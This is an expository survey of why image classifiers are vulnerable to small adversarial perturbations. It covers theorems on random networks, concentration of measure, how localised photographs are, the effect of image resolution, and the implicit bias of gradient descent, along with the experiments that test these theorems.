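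Suppose a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ has $d$ weights, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, so the input's values have a typical size of 1. Because the weights are independent of the input, the products in the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a score about 1 in size. The gradient of the score is $w$, whose length is also about 1, so a step of length about 1 along it is enough to change the score's sign. That step is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, by contrast, the weights matched the difference between the classes, so the products did not cancel.

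Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this reasoning to networks of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

Here $k$ is the number of neurons in the hidden layer and $\psi$ is the activation, the nonlinear function each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Each $w_j$ is a random vector of length about 1, and each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The sign of $f(x)$ is the network's answer. The argument has three steps.

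1. The output is small. The $k$ contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so after the division by $\sqrt{k}$ the output is about 1, however many neurons or inputs there are.
2. The gradient is large by comparison. Its length is also about 1. If the output simply grew at a steady rate from 0 at the origin to 1 at $x$, a distance of $\sqrt{d}$, the slope would be only $1/\sqrt{d}$.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. With a smooth activation, moving a distance $r$ changes it by roughly $r/\sqrt{d}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A step of a few units hardly affects it when $d$ is in the thousands.

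Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, state the same three facts in a form that makes the conclusion a matter of arithmetic. Let the output be at most $a$ in size and the gradient at least $C$ in length. Suppose that the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ anywhere within a distance $2a/C$ of the input. Take a step of that length straight along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output towards zero. The slope along the way never falls below $C - C/3 = 2C/3$, so the output changes by at least

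$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, and the sign flips.

The proof needs extra care for ReLU networks, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 and the gradient can change abruptly. Bubeck and colleagues counted neurons to show that a short step switches only a small share of them on or off, so the gradient, which is a sum over all the neurons, stays nearly the same. For ReLU networks they also found a single direction, independent of the input, that works as well as the gradient. Their experiments agreed with the theorem. With one hidden layer, and more than about 50 inputs and 50 neurons, a gradient step flipped the output's sign for every random input they tried. The same happened with up to six hidden layers once the networks were large enough.

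These are adversarial examples only in a limited sense. A random network's answers are neither right nor wrong, so the theorems show only that it gives opposite answers to nearly identical inputs.

### From shrinking layers to convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. The theorem covers ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient stays large throughout the neighbourhood, but not that it stays nearly constant. An attacker can therefore succeed by following the gradient in very small steps, but a single step isn't guaranteed to work. The required distance is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

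Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so the fragility comes from the network. Arguments based on concentration of measure instead rely on how the inputs are distributed, and they apply to every classifier. Daniely and Schacham consider their case more interesting because human vision suggests that robust classifiers exist.

They conjectured that the layers did not need to narrow, and later work gradually removed the assumption. Bubeck and colleagues covered wide two-layer networks and reduced the attack to a single step. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is vastly wider than another. Its bound on the perturbation still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ relative to the input, but it contains a constant that grows exponentially with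 depth.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. A random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers of suitable width very probably gives almost the same output for every input of a given length. It has no adversarial examples because it gives all these inputs the same answer, like the classifier that calls everything a cat. For CIFAR-10, $d^3$ is about 29 billion layers, which is far too deep to be practical.

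All these results applied only up to a certain width, so extremely wide networks might have been safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, ruled this out for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. They also allowed a much larger class of activations. They needed to show that the network is almost linear only along the gradient, whereas earlier proofs had shown this throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the network, so they fixed the part of the weights that determines how the first layer responds to $x$. The rest are still random and independent of that part, so ordinary probability theory applies to them.

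Most image classifiers of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. When those weights are random, a proof can rely on far fewer independent random numbers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width, using a geometric inequality about the set of all rotations of a space. The proof doesn't show how to find these examples, and its bound on their distance from the original input is larger than necessary.

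Daniely and Mehalel closed both gaps in February 2026. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ flips the answer of a random convolutional network, as long as most of the input values are not close to zero. The main difficulty was showing that no layer stretches a small change too much. They split each layer's input into wave patterns, which a convolution processes separately, and bounded how much the layer could stretch each one. But the proof assumes a fixed depth, widths that don't grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth variants of it.

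The distance can hardly be made shorter, because even for a single random weighted sum, changing the sign almost always takes a step of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

The quantity $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is the root-mean-square size of the input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture of medium brightness it is about 0.5, the same as the standard L2 budget. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 values, would change each by a little over two of the 255 brightness levels. The theorems leave a constant factor open, so the match is only rough, but the distances are similar in scale to the budgets used in experiments.

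### What training changes

The argument assumes a random network, and training interferes with every step of it. A random network's output is small because the contributions to it cancel. Standard training works against that cancellation by rewarding large differences between the right label's score and the others. It also changes the length of the gradient, and the theorems don't determine whether the output or the gradient grows faster.

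Daniely and Schacham tested networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ was 1. For most of 1,000 digits, they found an adversarial example within a few units, about the distance the theory gives for random weights. This suggests that the theory may also apply to trained networks, but the test covered only small networks on an easy task.

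Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, as the third step requires. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, had already measured this for several networks. A ReLU network is made up of flat pieces, and their algorithm finds every piece that a straight line passes through. The line from a picture to its fast-gradient-sign version crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. It would have stayed within one piece if the linear explanation were literally true. The gradient along this line also differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average.

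Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false. They are right that the gradients of trained networks are not nearly constant. However, their measure compares the whole gradient, across thousands of directions, while an attack only needs the loss to keep rising along its own path. A step can succeed even if the gradient changes in every other direction. The 2014 account is harder to reconcile with the finding that robustly trained networks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones. If too much linearity were the problem, robust training should have made networks less linear, so they would cross more pieces.

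The random-network theorems bear on why training that ignores robustness doesn't sometimes produce it by chance. Almost every random setting of the weights is fragile, so a network is very unlikely to be robust before training. But almost every random setting is also useless at recognising cats, and gradient descent reliably fixes that. Adversarial training starts from the same kind of random weights and produces far more robust networks. A fragile start therefore doesn't in itself prevent robustness, and the explanation has to come from what standard training does next.

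## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

If data fill a high-dimensional space evenly, geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable for almost any classifier. Unlike the results on random networks, the theorems that show this hold for any weights, but they apply only to certain kinds of data. Photographs are not among them, and a classifier can be both accurate and robust on realistic pictures. Pictures with more pixels are still easier to attack, and nobody has yet established why.

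### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds even a small share of the probability lies close to almost every point. This property, called concentration of measure, is easiest to see on a sphere.

On a globe, a circular cap around the North Pole with 0.1% of the surface extends only about 400 kilometres from the pole, and most places are thousands of kilometres from its edge. Now take a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.045 when $n$ is 500. Whichever direction counts as north, nearly every point is therefore within a few multiples of 0.045 of the equator. The height of a random point closely follows a bell curve, and a bell curve exceeds 3.09 standard deviations 0.1% of the time. So a cap with 0.1% of the surface has to reach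 down to a height of

$$\frac{3.09}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.14$$

above the equator, or about 8 degrees of latitude. A typical point is only about 0.14 from the cap, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

Suppose that a classifier gets 0.1% of this sphere wrong. Its errors needn't form a cap, but any other shape would be worse for the defender. A classical theorem shows that, of all regions with a given area, a cap is on average the farthest from the rest of the sphere. The average distance $d(E)$ to the nearest error therefore obeys, approximately,

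$$d(E) \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Better accuracy buys distance very slowly. With one error in a million the limit is 0.21, and doubling it from 0.14 to 0.28 takes an error rate of about three in ten billion.

### The two-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this bound in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a task they had invented. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on, in 500 dimensions, where the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3. Every point has a definite right answer, and the researchers could draw as many points as they liked.

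The researchers trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that pulls the point back onto its own sphere after each step, so the right answer never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

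The distance is less striking given that the two classes' spheres are 0.3 apart, so even the best possible boundary is only 0.15 from each. The result is surprising because the errors lie on the sphere itself, among points that the test could have drawn. They are also somewhat closer than they have to be, since the bound allows a distance of 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million.

With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors. With 100, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data in 500 dimensions. Where the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that geometry allows for that error rate, whatever the design.

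A perfect classifier escapes the bound, and one of the three designs could become perfect. Each of its hidden units squares a weighted sum. After a rotation of the input, its boundary is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

and it makes no errors if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. With a fresh supply of training points, every coefficient ended up in that range. With only a million training points, most of them ended up outside it, yet the network still got 20 million test points right. For a random point on the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and those that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker can undo this by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is above 1.

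Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether real data have a similar limit, and their result for handwritten digits was discouraging for the theory. They defined a hypothetical region of error that contained 1% of MNIST digits, placing it at the far end of the direction in which digits vary most. Its average L2 distance from a digit was 6.59, so a 1% error rate does not by itself force errors to be any closer than that. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3, so its errors were about five times closer than geometry required. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 1.4% and about 5.0, though a better attack might reduce the distance.

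### Theorems that cover every classifier

Other researchers extended the argument beyond spheres, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, review their assumptions. The most general result for pictures comes from Shafahi and colleagues in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019). They treat a picture as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. If a classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube, then a random picture from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

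$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

Here $U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, relative to a uniform distribution. The theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images.

If a class covered the cube evenly, $U$ would be 1. At a distance of 0.5, the standard limit for CIFAR-10, at least 85% of the class's pictures would then be misclassified or open to attack. At a distance of 1, over 99% would be. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, but in larger pictures the attacker can spread the same total change over more pixels, which makes the change to each pixel less visible.

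*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth function generates the pictures from normally distributed random numbers. Because these numbers concentrate in high dimensions, a small change to them is enough to reach another class, and the smooth function turns that change into a small change to the picture. This result also holds for any classifier, but only for pictures generated this way.

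Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) extends work by Mahloujifar and colleagues and relates clean accuracy to robust accuracy. It assumes that the data concentrate strongly and that the classifier makes some errors. Most inputs that the classifier gets right are then close to inputs that it gets wrong. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so this theorem, unlike that of Shafahi and colleagues, does not apply to it.

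### Photographs occupy very little of the space

The weak point is $U$. Nearly all points in the cube look like television static, and pictures of cats take up a tiny part of it. If a class fits into a small volume, its density there must be very high, and the formula may then give a probability below zero, which is uninformative.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal turned this objection into a theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* (2023). The theorem concerns classes in which nearly all the probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. They call such classes concentrated, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them localised, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. Localisation alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy small regions that touch. If the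 regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation in photographs of seeds and food and in AI-generated pictures. For each class, they found the directions in which its pictures vary and measured the smallest box, aligned with those directions, that contained all the pictures. They wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of values per picture. For seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072 and the average $\lambda$ was 0.80, which gives a volume of about $e^{-2458}$, or less than $10^{-1000}$.

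With a density that high, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reaches about 28. A perturbation of that size could change every value in the picture by half its range. Larger pictures were even more localised, with an average $\lambda$ of 2.91 for seeds at 96 × 96 pixels.

These volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had only 300 original photographs per class and made about a hundred altered copies of each, by flipping, rotating and cropping, to have enough pictures for the calculation. A larger collection would surely need bigger boxes. But the estimate would have to be wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude for the theorem to be useful at ordinary perturbation budgets, so the impossibility theorems, though correct, don't apply to photographs.

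### Room to attack beside the data

Localised data give the attacker a different opportunity, which is to move away from natural photographs. One estimate by Salvatore and colleagues is that the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways. Concentration is weak in so few dimensions. On a unit sphere in 20 dimensions, errors covering 0.1% of the surface can be about 0.67 from a random point on average, compared with 0.14 in 500 dimensions. But the attacker can also change a photograph in about 3,050 other directions, because the result doesn't have to be another natural photograph.

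*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls the number of these extra directions the codimension. The spheres in Gilmer's experiment have a codimension of only 1, and the errors lie on the spheres. With high codimension, a classifier can classify every natural picture correctly but still misclassify points just beside those pictures. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) says more generally that where data do not fill the space, adversarial examples can exist even for a classifier that is optimal on the data. *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2018) argues informally that a classifier's behaviour in the extra directions is essentially random, because the data don't constrain it.

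To be robust, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the data. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, and training examples cover very little of it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work this out for data on a flat subspace, with training points on a grid just dense enough that balls around them cover all the data. If the data have 20 dimensions and the space has 3,072, then by their formula these balls fill at most about one part in $10^{19}$ of the tube. A learning method that guarantees the right answer only inside the balls could still be wrong in nearly all of the tube.

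Still, a classifier need not make errors in the extra room. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, copies the label of the closest training example. When a picture moves straight away from the data, its distance to every training example grows, but the closest one usually stays the closest, so the label usually stays the same. Let $r$ be half the gap between the classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, whatever the codimension, a nearest-neighbour classifier is right throughout the tube if every possible data point is within $2(r-\epsilon)$ of a training example from its own class.

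The method that is reliable only inside balls needs examples twice as close together as nearest neighbour does. In one flat problem with $k$-dimensional data, it needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for $k = 20$. This method is a pessimistic model of adversarial training, since a real network may also classify points correctly outside the balls. Nearest neighbour is impractical too, because the number of examples it needs still grows exponentially with $k$. But the result shows that robust classifiers can exist even in high codimension when the classes are well separated.

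Geometry rules out the best possible robustness in every norm at once. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this for two spheres with the same centre. The boundary safest against L-infinity changes comes close to the inner sphere in L2 distance, and that distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of dimensions $d$ grows.

### Realistic pictures with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the most accurate possible classifier for real photographs, so it's hard to tell whether a network is fragile because of the data or because of its training. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by generating pictures from statistical models. They fitted a model to each class of real faces or digits, approximating the class by many flat, low-dimensional pieces, each with a little random noise around it. The generated pictures were slightly blurred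 but realistic. Because the researchers knew the exact probability of every picture under both classes, they could calculate the best classifier, which chooses the class under which the picture is more probable.

Whether this optimal classifier is robust depends on the noise. Suppose the noise is equally small in both classes and the closest pieces of the two classes are a distance $d$ apart. As the noise shrinks, almost every picture becomes safe from any change smaller than $d/2$. The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions.

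Suppose one class hardly varies in some direction while the other varies a good deal. A tiny step in that direction takes a picture outside the range of the first class but not of the second, so the optimal classifier changes its answer. This can happen even in two dimensions. Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for fragility.

They made 15 data sets with equal noise, 12 of faces and three of digits, and trained several classifiers on each. On all 15, the optimal classifier was robust and the convolutional network was accurate but fragile. For smiling and unsmiling faces, the average L2 change needed to flip the answer was as follows:

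| Classifier | Average L2 change |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 3.14 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible in these faces, and changes of about 3 were obvious. The kernel machine classifies a new picture by its similarity to stored training pictures, and its boundary lies as far from them as possible. It learned from the same pictures as the convolutional network, so a shortage of data can't explain the network's fragility. Training the network on up to a million pictures didn't help, nor did making it wider or deeper.

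This is the clearest evidence against the strong form of the geometric claim. The pictures have thousands of dimensions and an accurate, robust classifier exists for them, but standard training keeps a convolutional network from learning it. A theorem proves that the optimal classifier is robust, but the kernel machine's robustness has only been tested with attacks, and a stronger attack might find smaller changes that fool it.

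More importantly, Richardson and Weiss chose the equal noise themselves, and real photographs may lack that symmetry. On real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the kernel machine was again much harder to fool than the convolutional network, but on the CIFAR-10 pairs its clean accuracy was on average 7% lower. Those tests therefore leave open whether a classifier of real photographs can be both robust and as accurate as a convolutional network.

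### What happens as pictures get sharper

High dimension may make networks more fragile even if it doesn't make fragility inevitable. Comparing MNIST with ImageNet can't settle this, because their pictures differ in content as well as size. In a June 2026 study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues kept the content fixed by shrinking large pictures to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. One collection had 15 kinds of vegetable seed, another had 30 kinds of food, and the third had AI-generated pictures to be classified by which of ten generators had made them.

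They used four network designs, each with standard training and with three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. With a separate model for each resolution, this made 192 models. The attack changed each picture in small steps until the model got it wrong. The researchers recorded how large a change, measured as the mean squared change per value, was enough to fool the model on 90% of the pictures it had got right. For the most robust model at each resolution, the change needed fell about 15-fold for seeds, 6-fold for food and 23-fold for generators from the smallest pictures to the largest.

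In more familiar units, the typical (root-mean-square) change to each value and the total L2 length were:

| Task | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generators | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change to each value became less visible, but the total length of the change grew. The largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. If a fixed L2 length were always enough, as in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits, the change per pixel stayed the same. These results lie between these two cases, perhaps because a sharper photograph contains new detail and an enlarged digit has almost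 none.

The pattern varied among models. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the generator task, the mean squared change fell more than 130-fold, and even the total length of the change dropped, from about 0.29 to 0.16. Telling generators apart probably depends on faint traces that a small change can wipe out.

The change needed to produce a chosen wrong label also shrank in absolute terms as resolution increased. For seeds, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack at the lowest resolution and 2.3 times at the highest. For generators, the ratio was slightly higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the extra change needed for a targeted attack should vanish as dimension grows, but they assumed the same bounded density as Shafahi and colleagues, and their own measurements contradict that assumption.

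The study does not establish why the networks became easier to fool as the pictures got larger. Geometry, the way photographs are distributed, and the design of the networks could each contribute. One of the four designs makes the cause harder to isolate. It resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so the input to its image encoder was always the same size. It too became easier to fool with larger pictures, which still gave the attacker more values to alter.

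### How much of the space a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the set of all inputs, natural or not, that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if this set for "cat" fills most of the input space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

To sample a region, they start from a picture of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident of the class. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

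$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The participation ratio equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and 3,072 if CIFAR-10 samples vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 for a network with standard training and about 10 for natural pictures of the same class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50's regions had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, had regions of similar size for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

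Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional class regions. The most robust network had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of natural pictures. In its lowest-dimensional classes, some samples that started as noise became recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Low-dimensional regions were also farther from both random starting points and real photographs. The result for photographs makes the finding more relevant to actual attacks.

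To explain the link, Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model in which each region is a randomly placed ellipsoid. The squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still beyond an attacker's reach, since the longest perturbation allowed by the 8/255 budget has an L2 length of 1.74.

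The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility, because nobody trained any of the 18 networks to have lower-dimensional regions. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, or the lower dimension could be a result of robustness.

The sampling method could produce the correlation by itself. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so the starting points already have a participation ratio of about 3,072. A fragile network becomes confident after the sample has moved only a short way from its starting point, whereas a robust network requires a longer move, which leaves less of the original noise. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how far the samples moved. The variances are consistent with this. For standard networks they cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12, or about 0.08, in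 every direction.

The comparison with natural pictures is also uneven, because the network's region includes everything it would classify as a cat, while the natural set includes only actual photographs. People, too, would recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions. A fairer test of the theory would be to lower the dimension of a network's regions without adversarial training, measure that dimension with samples that don't start from noise, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

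## Why does gradient descent reach fragile networks when robust ones exist?

On some kinds of data, gradient descent provably leads to a fragile network, even though a robust network with the same architecture fits the training examples equally well. This is the best evidence for the claim that training causes fragility. The proofs apply only to networks with one hidden layer and to unusually tidy data, and a different activation function can reverse the result.

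The proofs rest on implicit bias. A large network can fit the same examples with many different settings of its weights, and implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these settings rather than others. Researchers first studied it because it might explain why large networks do well on new data despite having enough capacity to overfit, but it may also explain why these networks are fragile.

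### What happens after every answer is right

Take a network with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The sign of its output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ is its answer, and its logistic loss on one example is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-y\,\Phi(\theta; x)}\big)$$

This loss never reaches zero. Once the network gets every training example right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by making the outputs larger, so the weights keep growing.

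For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output is

$$\Phi(\theta; x) = \sum_{j} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Doubling every parameter multiplies this output by four at every input, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. A network is homogeneous if scaling all its parameters multiplies its output by a fixed power of the scale. The answers of such a network depend only on the direction of $\theta$, meaning the proportions between the weights, so the direction in which the weights grow matters.

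Once the outputs are large, the loss on an example is close to $e^{-y\Phi}$. An example on the correct side with an output of 5 contributes about 150 times as much loss as one with an output of 10. Training therefore works mostly on the examples with the smallest outputs.

Lyu and Li in 2019, and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020, proved where this leads. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If a homogeneous ReLU network at some point classifies every training example correctly and its loss then goes to zero, the direction of its weights converges to a stationary point of this problem:

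$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i$$

The solution has the smallest weights that still give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Equivalently, it has the largest margin relative to the size of the weights. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution (the KKT conditions), but it need not be optimal, even among nearby points.

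### A larger margin with less robustness

The distance from $x$ to a linear classifier's boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, so if the output is at least 1, smaller weights mean a longer distance and therefore more robustness. This relationship does not hold for networks with a hidden layer.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example that can be set in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. The 3,072 training inputs are all perpendicular to one another, and each has length $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55. Half are labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. Two networks each have one hidden neuron per input, with an outgoing weight $v_j$ equal to that input's label, and both output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on every training input.

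| | Network with thresholds | Network without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights $w_j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
| Bias $b_j$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| Smallest $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for the same function | 6,148 | 111 |
| L2 perturbation that flips an answer | more than 27 | 2.8 |

Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged. The third row gives the smallest total that such rescaling can reach.

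In the first network, the bias acts as a threshold. The sum inside each neuron is $+1$ at its own training input and $-1$ at all the others, so it is off for those. An attacker has to move an input by $\sqrt d/2$, about 28, before any other neuron switches on.

The second network has no thresholds, so half the incoming weight is enough. It has a much larger margin relative to its weights, but at each training input the other 3,071 neurons are exactly on the edge of switching on. An attacker can move a positive input slightly towards all 1,536 negative inputs at once:

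$$z = \frac{4}{d}\sum_{j:\,y_j=-1} x_j$$

Each negative neuron then outputs $4/d$, about 0.0013. As in a weighted sum with thousands of terms, these small outputs add up. Together they output 2, which takes the network's output from $+1$ to $-1$. The small moves are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the combined move has length $2\sqrt2$, about 2.8, in any number of dimensions.

### One perturbation that flips every training example

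The second network is only an illustration, and training need not end there. But Vardi and colleagues proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks of any width and with any starting weights, every stationary point has a similar weakness. Their data consist of $m$ examples in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt d$, that are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random directions in high dimensions are. For example, two random inputs of length 55 in 3,072 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 55, while the inner product of an input with itself is about 3,072.

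They first showed that a robust network exists. If no inner product between two examples is larger than $c\,d$ in size, for some $c$ below 1, a network with one neuron per example and suitable thresholds fits the data. It withstands every perturbation up to

$$\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$$

In 3,072 dimensions, this is about 14 when $c$ is close to zero. The orthogonal example does better because the bound in the general proof is not tight.

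The proof that training leads elsewhere has four steps.

1. At a stationary point, each neuron's incoming weights are a combination of training examples, $w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, s_{ij}\, x_i$. Here $\lambda_i$ is zero or positive, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is on at example $i$, 0 if it is off, and something in between if it is exactly on the edge.
2. Every training example has an output of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, so none has any margin to spare.
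3. Let $u = \sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the training examples weighted by their labels. Moving a positive example in the direction $-u$ lowers the sum inside every neuron with a positive outgoing weight, and raises it inside every neuron with a negative one. This is because each example in $w_j$ also appears in $u$, where it contributes $d$ to their inner product, and the other terms are too small to cancel that.
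4. Some of the negative neurons may be off at first, but they cannot be far below their thresholds. The first part of the move switches them on, and the rest raises their combined contribution by at least 2. The output falls from $+1$ to $-1$ or lower.

Negative examples flip when the attacker moves them in the direction $+u$. If the classes are reasonably balanced, the perturbation needed has length at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. So if the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension, this length stays bounded, while the robust network withstands perturbations whose length grows like $\sqrt d$.

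The theorem describes how these lengths grow, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a picture of ordinary size. With 1,024 perpendicular examples, the most the theorem allows in 3,072 dimensions, the constants in the proof bound the perturbation's length at about 88, which is longer than the inputs. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, the perturbations were far smaller than the proof's bounds, and well below $\sqrt d$.

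The result matches two earlier observations. One is that a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, can fool a network on many different pictures. Here, one pattern works on every training example when it is either added or subtracted. The other is that adversarial examples transfer between networks. The pattern depends only on the training examples, so networks with different widths and starting weights share it if they trained on the same data. But this doesn't explain why adversarial digits transferred in 2013 between networks trained on separate halves of the data, because each half would produce its own pattern.

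### How many examples the theorem allows

The theorem requires

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

where $p$ is the largest inner product, in size, between two different examples. For randomly chosen inputs in 3,072 dimensions, this allows only about eight examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and many of them closely resemble one another.

Vardi and colleagues also proved a version in which only the examples exactly on the margin have to meet this condition. The rest of the data set can then be any size and contain clusters. However, nobody can easily tell before training how many examples will be on the margin.

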